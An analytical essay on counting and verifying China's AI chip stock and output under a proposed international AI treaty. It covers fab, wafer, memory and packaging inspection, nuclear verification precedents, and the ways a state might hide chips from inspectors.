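ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied about 2.4 million of their own AI chips by roughly the end of 2025. Legal and smuggled imports bring the total in China to about 4.8 million chips, with the computing power of 1.8 to 2 million H100s. About half of the chips are therefore domestic, and many of those have only Chinese sales records. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would take the total past 6 million.

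ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese AI companies need, is 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This is close to its first estimate, but both totals include about a million of these that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the agreement does not test the estimate of the stock inside China.

The Chinese government may already have its own figure. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This is close to the outside estimates but at least 200,000 below them, a gap at least forty times a threshold of 5,000.

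Unpackaged dies are much harder to estimate. Huawei has had trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory, so it may have more processor dies than it can turn into chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says that much of Huawei's Ascend production still draws on its stockpile of TSMC dies. TSMC made about 2.9 million, and Huawei's output up to the end of 2025 would have used 2.5 to 2.8 million if SMIC had contributed none. That would leave 100,000 to 400,000 TSMC dies, enough for 40,000 to 160,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses, with the computing power of roughly 30,000 to 120,000 H100s. If some of the chips used SMIC dies, more TSMC dies would be left over.

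Dies are also easier to hide than servers. A hundred thousand dies of this size fit on about 1,250 wafers, which would fill 50 standard 25-wafer carriers. Stored dies use no electricity and have no network connection. But they are useless as AI chips without memory, so inspectors should count the stock of high-bandwidth memory on the same day.

Inspectors have to subtract failed and discarded chips from the total, which ChinaTalk's estimate does not do. If 5 percent of the legally imported chips had already failed, that would be almost 100,000 chips, and a government that had hidden that many could claim they had failed. Under the MIRI draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, but this rule does not help with chips thrown away years earlier. An owner could offer the remains, a warranty claim or a repair shop's records as evidence for those chips. Nvidia's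 warranty records would cover many of its legal sales but not smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring repair shops as part of the black market, and suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody can repair them and use them in secret.

### MIRI's plan for finding the existing chips

The MIRI draft would have each government find its own country's chips while other parties check the search. Owners would have to report every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The authorities would compare those reports with sales records, enter the clusters in a register and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, and their owners could keep the chips. Smaller clusters would move into larger facilities, and their owners could use them remotely.

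The search starts with the largest clusters, which are the most urgent to find and hold most of the chips. The last column of the table is an estimate of how much each stage would depend on the Chinese government being honest.

| Deadline | Clusters to find (H100-equivalents) | Main steps | Dependence on the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | over 10,000 | Staff go to the sites to stop removals, with aircraft watching | Low for finding the sites, higher for getting in |
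| Day 10 | over 1,000 | Server makers' records, interviews with builders, visits to sites with unusual power use | Low for Nvidia chips, high for Huawei's |
| Day 100 | over 100 | Owners' reports, escorted moves to declared sites | High |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | Long domestic search for small clusters | Very high |

These dates conflict with Article V of the draft, which gives each party 120 days to locate, register and consolidate every covered cluster. The staged plan in the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Two years is more realistic for such small clusters, but it also gives a dishonest government longer to hide chips, a drawback of working in stages that Scher and colleagues admit.

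A better arrangement would have China submit its whole register at the start, including the chips that inspectors would not reach for a year or more. China could still correct honest mistakes, but if inspectors found an unlisted cluster, it could no longer claim that it was still compiling the register.

The plan also proposes too weak a check on sales records. It suggests that international inspectors could check limited samples instead of complete records. A sample can show whether the sales in Huawei's ledger happened as described, but not whether Huawei left any out. For domestic chips, the inspectors would therefore need the full ledger and something to compare it with.

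Other parts of the plan would find chips held by private owners but not those in a state project. Chinese police could run sting operations against smugglers, and compensation could persuade a university to hand over an old cluster, but neither would expose chips that the police were protecting. Interviews have a similar weakness if the government chooses the witnesses. Satellite images, foreign sellers' invoices and reports from whistleblowers who can reach inspectors directly depend much less on the government's good faith. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that consolidating chips may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search.

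### South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have twice had to work out what a secretive state had made before they arrived, with opposite results. Both cases fell under the older form of safeguards, which repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its first declaration to the IAEA listed its nuclear material but not the bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk revealed only in March 1993. Inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a closed pilot plant had produced since the late 1970s.

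The IAEA's inspectors used the plant's operating records, which had survived even though South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents. Natural uranium contains a small, known share of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment doesn't change the total amount. The uranium-235 that went into the plant therefore had to equal the amount in the product, in the waste and left in the equipment. At first the totals did not match. South Africa supplied more records, allowed inspectors to visit any site they had reason to see and let them question former staff. In September 1993, nearly two years after the work began, the IAEA told its member states that it was reasonable to conclude that the plant's output was consistent with the uranium fed into it.

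In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors took samples. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations in different years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from separating it.

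The IAEA therefore knew the declaration was wrong, but not whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. It asked to visit two sites that it suspected held more waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced it would leave the treaty. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about the reactor's history.

China's chip industry could supply records as detailed as South Africa's. A modern fab uses a database to track each batch of wafers from machine to machine, and its test equipment records which dies worked. Inspectors could compare SMIC's databases for past years with invoices for blank wafers, Huawei's purchases of dies and memory, and delivery records from Huawei's customers. For Huawei's older chips, they could also use TSMC's records of the Sophgo order and the accounts of Samsung and SK Hynix, none of which China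 controls.

The count would be less precise than South Africa's, however. Uranium-235 does not disappear during enrichment, but the number of working dies on a wafer varies, and a wafer of Ascend 910C dies might provide 16 or 40. A fab that got 40 and recorded 16 would look like a fab with a poor yield. The original test data could expose the false record, provided nobody had altered them. China's fabs are also still running, unlike the South African plant, so SMIC would have commercial secrets to protect.

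Chips also lack anything as reliable as the americium clock, and serial numbers are the nearest substitute. If Huawei numbered a model consecutively and declared 1 million of them, finding a chip numbered 1,300,000 would show that the declaration was too low, but not how many chips were missing. Huawei could also defeat the test by issuing numbers out of order.

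## Counting production inside a declared fab

After inspectors count the chips China already has, they have to keep adding the new ones its fabs make. They can at least go inside the fabs China has declared. In an appendix on accounting for AI chips, Baker considers two ways a state could still get secret chips out of a declared fab. It could declare all its machines but under-report what they make, or it could run extra machines it never declared.

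To catch under-reporting, Baker would fit instruments to the chip-making machines or their power supplies, look for unexplained purchases of materials and watch the gates for unexplained shipments. To catch hidden machines, inspectors would search the plant, compare its rooms with the plans and watch for machines or parts coming in. Baker says the scheme is "not a policy suggestion", but estimates that its best parts could together detect at least 90 percent of attempts.

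That estimate rests on how well similar methods have worked in nuclear arms control. Nobody appears to have tried them in a working fab. The closest precedent Baker mentions is probably the nuclear deal with Iran, which had the IAEA continuously monitor the areas where Iran made centrifuges.

### What a treaty would require of the fab

Article VI of the MIRI draft treaty (Scher et al.) would require fab monitoring. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until its owner installs it in a declared data centre. The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip factory to an unwritten annex.

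A fab without monitoring would have to stop making AI chips until the treaty's technical body approved its monitoring arrangements. This gives China a reason to let inspectors in, but the rule is hard to enforce at a fab that also makes phone chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a fab has shut down. That could work for a plant that has closed completely, but a fab that had stopped making only its AI chips would look much the same from outside as one still making both kinds. Inspectors would have to go inside to tell the difference, and the fab is under the order because they don't have that access.

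The treaty's governing council could also cap each year's production of AI chips, so that no party could build up a large stock and then withdraw. A cap would give the fab's owner a commercial reason to hide output, in addition to any reason the government had. If monitoring is not feasible, the paper's fallback is to ban new AI chips. The world would lose useful chips, but the inspectors' job would be much simpler, because any wafer of AI dies in the fab would be a violation and nobody would have to agree on how many of its dies worked.

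### The plant and its machines

An inspection would start with what the IAEA calls design information verification. Inspectors walk through the plant with the operator's plans, look for rooms missing from the plans, and list each machine by model and serial number. They have to repeat this because plants change. Baker suggests leaving cameras and microphones in data centres to detect building work between visits, and inspectors could do the same in a fab.

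The list of machines can also be used to estimate the fab's maximum output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing this estimate on the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines. Suppose each lithography machine exposes 250 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time, making 144,000 exposures in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 70 exposures, ten machines can finish about 20,600 wafers a month. If a fab with ten machines declared 10,000 wafers, it would need to explain why the figure was less than half its maximum. A declaration of 18,000 would look reasonable, but the fab could still make about 2,600 more.

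Wasil and colleagues add that inspectors who found extreme-ultraviolet machines would have a good idea of what kinds of chips the plant could make. This would not help much at SMIC, which makes its 7 nm dies by exposing some layers several times on an older type of machine that other fabs use for much simpler chips.

Inspectors also have to decide where the plant ends. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that an automated overhead track, or "wafer bridge", can carry wafers between two SMIC buildings. The buildings work as a single fab, but American export rules treat them as two. One is on the American trade blacklist because it makes advanced dies, while the other can import many foreign machines because it officially runs only older processes. Patel and colleagues clearly believe that SMIC uses the bridge to share machines between the buildings, but they offer no direct evidence.

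The bridge is a problem for a wafer count even if SMIC has never misused it. If a treaty copied the American boundary, SMIC could start a wafer in the declared building, finish it next door and send it out through an unmonitored gate. The inspected site should therefore include every building a wafer can reach without passing a monitored gate.

Patel and colleagues describe other suspicious neighbours, such as Pengjin, which is free to import most equipment and was building a plant across the street from the blacklisted chipmaker PXW. They argue that export controls should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. Inspectors probably don't need to treat them that way, because anything moved between two monitored plants has to pass through two gates.

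### One month of wafers

The fab's database tracks each wafer by number. Wafers spend about six months in the plant, so a fab that starts 20,000 a month has roughly 120,000 in progress. One month's balance might be:

> 118,000 in progress + 20,000 started − 18,600 shipped − 400 scrapped = 119,000 still in progress

If inspectors find only 118,940 wafers, 60 are missing. With a die yield of 50 percent and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 60 wafers of Ascend 950 dies would make about 1,700 chips.

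Counting 119,000 wafers by hand would be very disruptive. The yearly stocktake at a large nuclear plant can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks, according to an IAEA account that Baker cites, and such stocktakes usually involve a shutdown. In estimating costs for AI chips, Baker assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping the fab, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

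Inspectors could instead check a sample, drawing wafer numbers at random from the fab's database and asking to see those wafers. To hide 10,000 Ascend 950s, which have the computing power of about 5,000 H100s, a state would need about 350 wafers at the same yields. If 350 of the 120,000 wafers in the database were missing, about 1,000 random draws would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. To find wafers that are in the building but not in the database, inspectors would open carriers at random and look up the numbers on the wafers inside.

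The table shows how inspectors could check each of the fab's records, and what the fab would give away by sharing them.

| Record | Who controls it | Independent check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and machine list | The fab | Walk-through, satellite images, machine makers' sales records | Capacity and sources of equipment |
| Blank wafers received | The fab and its supplier | Supplier's invoices, a count at the gate | Total output |
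| Tracking database | The fab | Random wafers and carriers | Order of process steps, customers' volumes |
| Exposure and mask logs | The fab | Inspectors' own counter on each lithography machine, sealed mask store | Number of layers, share of work repeated |
| Test results | The fab or a testing company | Retests of random dies | Yield |
| Scrap | The fab | Inspectors watch the destruction | Yield and causes of failure |
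| Wafers shipped | The fab and its customer | Cameras at the gate, the customer's receipts | Customers' volumes |

The exposure logs are useful because a wafer missing from the database still has to go through the lithography machines. At 70 exposures each, 350 hidden wafers would need 24,500 exposures. The whole fab makes about 1.4 million a month, so over six months the hidden wafers would add only 0.3 percent to the total. Fabs also redo exposures that come out badly aligned, and a small change in the number of repeats could hide the extra exposures.

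Photomasks, the glass plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of one design, allow a more precise test. A secret run of 350 wafers would use every mask in the set 350 extra times, whereas genuine repeat exposures should mostly involve the layers that are hardest to align. The operator could evade this test with a second, undeclared set of masks, so inspectors would need to keep the masks in a sealed store and have their own counter on each lithography machine.

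Scher and Thiergart rate inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs, including inventory audits, as highly feasible in under a year. That timeline is believable for inspectors who read records and open carriers. Instruments on the machines would probably take longer, because engineers would have to design them, show that they do not contaminate the wafers and persuade both sides that they are not spying devices. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that work on equipment to verify a 1987 missile treaty began years before the parties signed it.

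### Telling AI wafers from phone wafers

SMIC makes phone processors as well as Ascend dies, so accounting for every wafer would not show how many AI dies it had made. If a fab shipped 17,000 wafers that it described as phone wafers, but 350 of them carried AI dies, the wafer count would still balance. The wafer supplier's invoices would not show the difference either, because both kinds of die start on the same blank wafers. Scher and Thiergart have a similar doubt about tracking raw materials in general, which they rate as only moderately feasible.

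Anyone can tell the two kinds of wafer apart by the grid of dies, because a wafer holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies but about 460 phone dies of 137 mm². Inspectors who checked about 145 of the 17,000 wafers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 350. A simple camera could photograph all 17,000 without showing any of the circuits.

Scher and colleagues say that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. At the fab, however, the dies do not yet have this memory attached. They also say that it is difficult to judge a chip's function and capabilities from the outside. Both claims can be true because the size of a die separates today's AI processors from phone processors, but does not show how powerful the die is, or whether a large die is for AI or for an ordinary server.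 To find that out, inspectors could compare sample dies with a declared design under a microscope. Wasil and colleagues suggest sampling chips partway through production, though their aim is to check for required monitoring features.

Designers could also make the dies harder to tell apart. The Ascend 950's dies are already much smaller than the 910C's. To deceive a camera, a state could divide an AI processor into dies the size of phone chips and join them during packaging, though the result would probably be slower. Inspectors would then depend on examining samples under a microscope and on their control of the masks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* gives a rule that fabs may make only authorised designs as an example of what inspections could enforce. Such a rule would at least make every unfamiliar die a violation.

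Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking the dies themselves. They write that nobody knows how to verify the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it, or how to prove that two chips are identical. This is a serious problem for agreements that rely on monitoring circuits built into each chip. It matters much less for a count, because altering a die's circuits doesn't change the number of dies, and destroying one of the 143 dies on a wafer to check it loses less than 1% of them.

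### Yield and scrap

Counting becomes much harder when the fab tests its dies. Patel and colleagues could report only that yields on advanced Chinese chips were "rumored to be poor". Inspectors could see the fab's test results but would still need a way to check them.

Suppose a fab finishes 2,500 wafers of Ascend 950 dies in a month. The wafers carry 357,500 dies, half of which work. The table shows what the fab could hide by declaring a lower yield.

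| Declared yield (true yield 50%) | Working dies declared | Working dies written off | Hidden chips after packaging | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 175,175 | 3,575 | 1,430 | 715 |
| 48% | 171,600 | 7,150 | 2,860 | 1,430 |
| 45% | 160,875 | 17,875 | 7,150 | 3,575 |
| 40% | 143,000 | 35,750 | 14,300 | 7,150 |

If the fab understated its yield by five percentage points, it would pass a national limit of 5,000 H100-equivalents in only two months. The yield of a fairly new process can easily change by five points for innocent reasons, so a declared yield of 45 percent would not look suspicious.

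Retesting the rejected dies would expose an understated yield if the working dies were still among them. At a declared yield of 45 percent, the fab would reject 196,625 dies, and one in eleven would work. Inspectors who retested 32 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one working die. But a dishonest operator would remove the working dies first and replace them with dead ones from elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to retest the dies while they were still on the wafer, then keep the wafers sealed until the fab or packaging plant cut them up.

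A better solution is a balance that does not use the yield. If the MIRI draft's rule for broken chips also applied to dies, the fab in the example would have to account for all 357,500. Each die would either go to the packaging plant under seal or be crushed in front of an inspector, so the fab could not keep any back by reporting a false yield. The rule would also cover flawed dies that Huawei might otherwise sell as slower chips.

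Inspectors would have to watch the destruction of nearly 180,000 dies a month at this one fab, and engineers who wanted to study failed dies would have to keep them under seal. An inspector would probably have to be there all the time. Scher and colleagues mention two American precedents. The nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are present.

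Whole wafers that break or fail partway through production need the same treatment. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the pieces of ten wafers should weigh about 1.3 kilograms. But the blank wafers that fabs use to test their machines weigh almost the same, so inspectors would also have to look for the pattern on the pieces.

### Watching the gates

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. According to Scher and colleagues, the treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at plants that had made such missiles. Inspectors could watch the gates continuously and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry one, but they could not go inside the plants. This worked partly because a missile can only leave a factory in a very large vehicle.

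Dies are far easier to carry. The 10,000 Ascend 950s in the earlier example need about 25,000 working dies. Once cut from the wafers, they would weigh about 18 kilograms, take up about 8 litres and fit in a rucksack. The 350 whole wafers would weigh only 45 kilograms and fill 14 carriers. Guards would have to screen every employee, rubbish lorry and machine part that left the plant.

A fab also ships lawful wafers every day, so inspectors would have to check that each carrier held the wafers on its label, whereas INF inspectors only had to recognise a forbidden missile. Baker's proposals for data centres include a rule, based on IAEA practice, that owners must keep chips for a minimum time before shipping them. A fab could likewise send inspectors a list of outgoing wafers and hold the carriers for two days to give inspectors time to open some. The carriers would then need an unbroken chain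 of custody to the packaging plant.

Portal monitoring would therefore be a poor way to count dies, but it would still be worth having. It would stop a state from removing hidden wafers by the lorryload and make it hard to bring in an undeclared lithography machine, which is much too big to carry in by hand.

### Trade secrets

Harack and colleagues doubt that the leading chip companies and their governments would accept mutual verification of chip production, because it could expose trade secrets. They expect governments to treat such leaks as an economic risk and perhaps a military one. They also say an inspector walking through a data centre would notice little that was secret. Competitors would, however, like to know a fab's choice of machines, the order of its steps and above all its yield.

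SMIC has a further reason to worry about disclosing its machine list, which would show what foreign equipment it had acquired despite American controls, and perhaps through which companies. That would give American inspectors evidence for the next round of sanctions. An agreement would probably have to forbid using the list this way, and China might not trust the United States to comply.

Other industries admit inspectors despite commercial secrecy, though. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects plants that make toxic chemicals and their ingredients. Inspectors tour the plant, draw up a plan, carry out the inspection and review the plant's records. A fab could limit what inspectors see, for example by covering the control screens or using cameras that show the grid of dies but not the circuits.

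Cryptography could let inspectors check records in the database without seeing all of it. Harack and colleagues describe a method that uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. It is practically impossible to alter the file and still get the same string. A fab could give inspectors one string for each wafer's record every day and keep the records to itself. If the inspectors later asked about 50 wafers, the fab would show them only those 50 records, and they could use the strings to confirm that nobody had changed them. The fab could still have entered false data originally, so inspectors would also need to open carriers and count exposures.

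None of this has been tested realistically. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team thinks of ways to cheat and another tries to catch them. For fabs, the two sides could go further and run a trial at an older plant that makes car chips, which has fewer secrets to protect. The operator would try to get 350 wafers out of the building without telling the inspectors when.

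## Counting at memory makers and packaging plants

Sealed carriers of wafers go from the fab to a packaging plant, where inspectors can count again. There the processor dies need high-bandwidth memory, which SMIC does not make. The memory comes from other companies that keep their own records, and a plant cannot finish more Ascend 910Cs than it has memory for. To hide finished chips, a state would have to falsify the records of both the fab and the memory maker in matching proportions.

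### From dies to a finished chip

Memory makers typically build each stack from eight or 12 dies of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* describes the method chosen by CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. Machines tack each die onto the one below with heat, heat the whole stack again to complete the joints, and then fill the gaps with a liquid moulding compound. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* calls a stack that passes its tests a "known-good stacked die".

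The packaging plant mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, and tests the sealed assembly as one chip. A failure can waste good memory and processors. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts the memory at half of an AI chip's production cost.

A finished AI chip is much easier to recognise than a wafer. At the fab, inspectors may need a microscope and a declared design to tell an AI die from a large server die. After packaging, they can see the processor dies with the memory around them, using X-rays if a lid is in the way. They can also plug the chip in and measure its speed. Epoch AI used a single purported image of Huawei's Ascend 950PR to identify two compute dies in the centre and memory modules that sit too far from them to be high-bandwidth memory.

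### Shavit's chain of custody

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chain of custody from the fab to the data centre. Monitors at the fab count the wafers. Each wafer, and later each die, then travels between sites by secure transport that inspectors can verify. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, its unique number goes into a register of owners that all parties trust. The register must be updated when owners resell or damage chips.

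Afterwards, inspectors choose chips from the register at random and ask the owners to produce them. They check the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, to confirm that it is the chip they chose and that the owner has not secretly sold it. An owner who does not want inspectors in the data centre can remove the server's storage drives and send it to a neutral site. If one owner reports many chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the inspectorate investigates.

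Shavit designed these checks mainly to catch forbidden training runs, which requires far more checks than counting chips does. He estimates that a world stock of 10 million chips would need 232,000 checks a year, enough work for about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Finding out whether 10,000 chips had vanished from a register of 1.5 million would take only about 450 checks, as with the teardowns.

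The last-holder rule works when a company fears its government. If Beijing itself had ordered the diversion, punishing the packaging plant would achieve nothing, so a treaty should add missing dies to the country's total of unaccounted-for chips. Random checks cover only the chips listed in the register, so it also matters who fills it in. It would be safer for inspectors to enter each chip's number themselves when it passes its final test than to wait until it reaches an owner.

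Shavit warns that packaging is spread over more sites than fabrication. Every extra site adds another shipment in which dies could go missing and another place to monitor.

### Matching memory with processors

At the packaging plant, three counts should agree:

> memory stacks used ÷ stacks per chip = processor dies used ÷ dies per chip = chips that passed + chips that failed

An Ascend 910C contains eight memory stacks and two processor dies. Suppose a plant receives 2 million stacks and 500,000 dies in six months and uses them all. Either figure gives 250,000 assemblies. If 80 percent of them pass the final test, the plant should have 200,000 working chips and 50,000 failed ones. Inspectors should keep the failed ones under seal, or the plant could hide working chips by declaring a lower packaging yield.

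Suppose the memory makers' invoices show 2.08 million stacks. The extra 80,000 are enough for 10,000 assemblies, which would yield 8,000 working chips with the computing power of about 6,000 H100s. That would exceed a limit of 5,000 H100s, but the gap could have an innocent explanation.

| Possible explanation | How inspectors could test it |
|---|---|
| The stacks are in storage | Count and seal them |
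| They were on the road when the period ended | Look for them in the next period's deliveries |
| The plant damaged them before assembly | Ask for the remains |
| They went into another company's chips | Check that company's balance |
| Someone diverted them | Look for about 20,000 missing processor dies |

Memory alone does not make an AI chip, so missing memory stacks are much more worrying if a matching number of processor dies is missing too. A state could divert both parts before they reached the packaging plant, and the plant's own count would still balance. Inspectors therefore have to compare the plant's receipts with what the fab and the memory maker shipped.

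The three counts have to refer to the same chips. A processor wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend, while Epoch AI allows five months for a memory wafer. A chip finished in December would therefore contain a processor from a wafer started in April and memory from a wafer started in July. When Epoch AI allowed for the memory delay and treated forecasts of memory capacity as year-end figures, its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic memory fell by three quarters.

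Inspectors also need to count stacks rather than gigabytes. Huawei lists the Ascend 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes of memory. Both versions have four stacks, and Epoch AI thinks the 96-gigabyte version uses shorter ones. An inspector who estimated the number of chips by dividing total gigabytes by 144 would miss a third of the 96-gigabyte chips.

### The stockpile from before the controls

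Most of the memory in the chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 was foreign, as the teardowns suggested. The United States announced export controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks by then, with Samsung supplying 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Grunewald and Akula appear to attribute all 13 million to Samsung. Samsung's invoices, which China does not control, would resolve the discrepancy.

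Epoch AI uses the stockpile to estimate how many chips Huawei could still make at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and lost 20 percent of its chips in packaging. The older Ascend 910B has four stacks of this type.

> Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
>
> in finished chips: 300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8 = 6.08 million
>
> used, including packaging losses: 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million
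>
> left over: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 910Cs

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share, which is a guess. If Huawei had received 90 percent of the stacks, it would have had enough left for 410,000 chips. Patel and colleagues say all 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, but their figure assumes no packaging losses. With a 20 percent loss, the stacks would be enough for 1.3 million.

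Smuggled memory adds more uncertainty. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung memory to very simple processors that appeared to comply with the controls, so that buyers in China could easily remove the memory. An inspector who searched customs records only for memory would have missed these shipments. Patel and colleagues believed by September 2025 that this route had closed. Epoch AI still assumes some smuggling in 2026, and thinks memory smuggled in 2025 left Huawei with enough extra stock for another 150,000 910Cs. It inferred the quantities from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

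### Chinese memory in 2026

With the foreign stockpile running out, Huawei needs Chinese memory, and forecasts of the 2026 supply differ widely.

| Forecast for 2026 | Domestic stacks | AI chips they would support |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | about 2 million, from CXMT | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| Grunewald and Akula | about 7 million | about 600,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei's share only | about 1.2 million, implied by its chip estimate | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs |

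Grunewald and Akula write "7 million (primarily HBM3) dies", but their figure of 600,000 chips follows only if they mean stacks. Seven million dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks of eight, enough for about 77,000 chips under their assumptions.

Even the lower forecasts may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published after CXMT's October results, reports that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT reportedly began mass production of the older HBM2 in 2024. But according to ZDNet Korea, its orders for HBM3 materials in April 2026 were still only large enough for samples, and an industry source doubted that volume production would start that year.

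CXMT has started a trial run of the next generation, HBM3E, and Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing the memory with their processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that only 20 to 30 percent of the output is usable, compared with about 70 percent at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited production before the end of 2026.

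Low yields make it easy to hide memory. Suppose CXMT builds 8 million stacks and 25 percent of them work. If it declares a yield of 24 percent, it can hide 80,000 good stacks, enough for 16,000 Ascend 950DTs after packaging losses, or about 8,000 H100-equivalents. As with processor dies at the fab, inspectors would have to account for every stack, good or bad.

Other Chinese companies are further behind. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any production. Fujian Jinhua makes older DRAM, mostly for Huawei, and has not shown that it can make high-bandwidth memory. SwaySure, which reportedly has Huawei's backing, is still building its first line.

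The in-house memory in Huawei's Ascend 950 chips is harder to trace to a factory. Huawei has given few production details, according to The Straits Times, though Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei developed the memory with CXMT. Huawei has no memory fab, so an inspector would have to ask which company makes the dies and which stacks them.

The planned DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia would use 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would need 640,000 memory stacks, or 800,000 with packaging losses. Epoch AI says the old Samsung stacks do not fit this chip. If Huawei delivers the order, the memory must have come from smugglers or from Chinese production much larger than the public evidence suggests. Inspectors could check the source by asking Huawei for the memory invoices.

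### Whether memory or processors limit output

Most of the evidence suggests that high-bandwidth memory limits the output of chips that need it. Reuters' sources say Chinese AI chipmakers have struggled to get enough of it and pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs complicate their efforts to expand. Patel and colleagues say that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

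DeepSeek's founder blames manufacturing capacity instead. Both explanations may be right for different chips. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 output to be 950PRs, which it thinks use a more plentiful type of memory, so a shortage of processor dies could well be what limits their production.

A memory shortage helps a verifier. It keeps the maximum number of 910Cs and 950DTs low, and a state that diverts memory to a secret project has fewer chips left for customers who are already waiting.

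### Who runs the packaging plants

Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging because foreign chipmakers outsourced the work to them. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as examples. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack memory, and that Huawei wants to bring packaging under its own control. The large memory makers in South Korea and the United States do their own stacking. An inspector in China may therefore have to follow memory wafers from CXMT to a separate company before there are any stacks to count.

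There are few public figures for how many AI chips these companies can package, but Huawei's output implies a minimum. To finish 1.5 million chips in 2026 with a 20 percent loss, the plants would have to assemble almost 1.9 million, or about 156,000 a month. Tongfu has reportedly made HBM2 samples with CXMT, but its filings mention packaging only ordinary DRAM and flash memory, so company reports are a poor guide to which sites inspectors should visit.

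CXMT is building its own plant in Shanghai to stack and package memory, at a cost of at least $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware reports a planned capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a stack, that is enough memory for only 7,500 Ascend 950DTs a month, but if it is a wafer, the capacity is many times larger. Wafers seem more likely, because Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would be using 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory in 2026.

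A secret packaging plant would also be easier to equip than a secret fab. Packaging does not need the most advanced lithography machines, and Chinese companies can still import most of the equipment for bonding dies and wafers together. That makes it more important to count and seal dies before they leave the fab.

### When the memory check weakens

The check fails for AI chips that use ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware mentions a Chinese chip that runs AI models using LPDDR5X, a low-power type of DRAM, and another company that bonds DRAM directly onto the processor. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, because of the chip's picture and modest memory speed, but Tom's Hardware says it uses high-bandwidth memory. If Epoch is wrong, Huawei has found high-bandwidth memory for 750,000 more chips than the known supply can explain.

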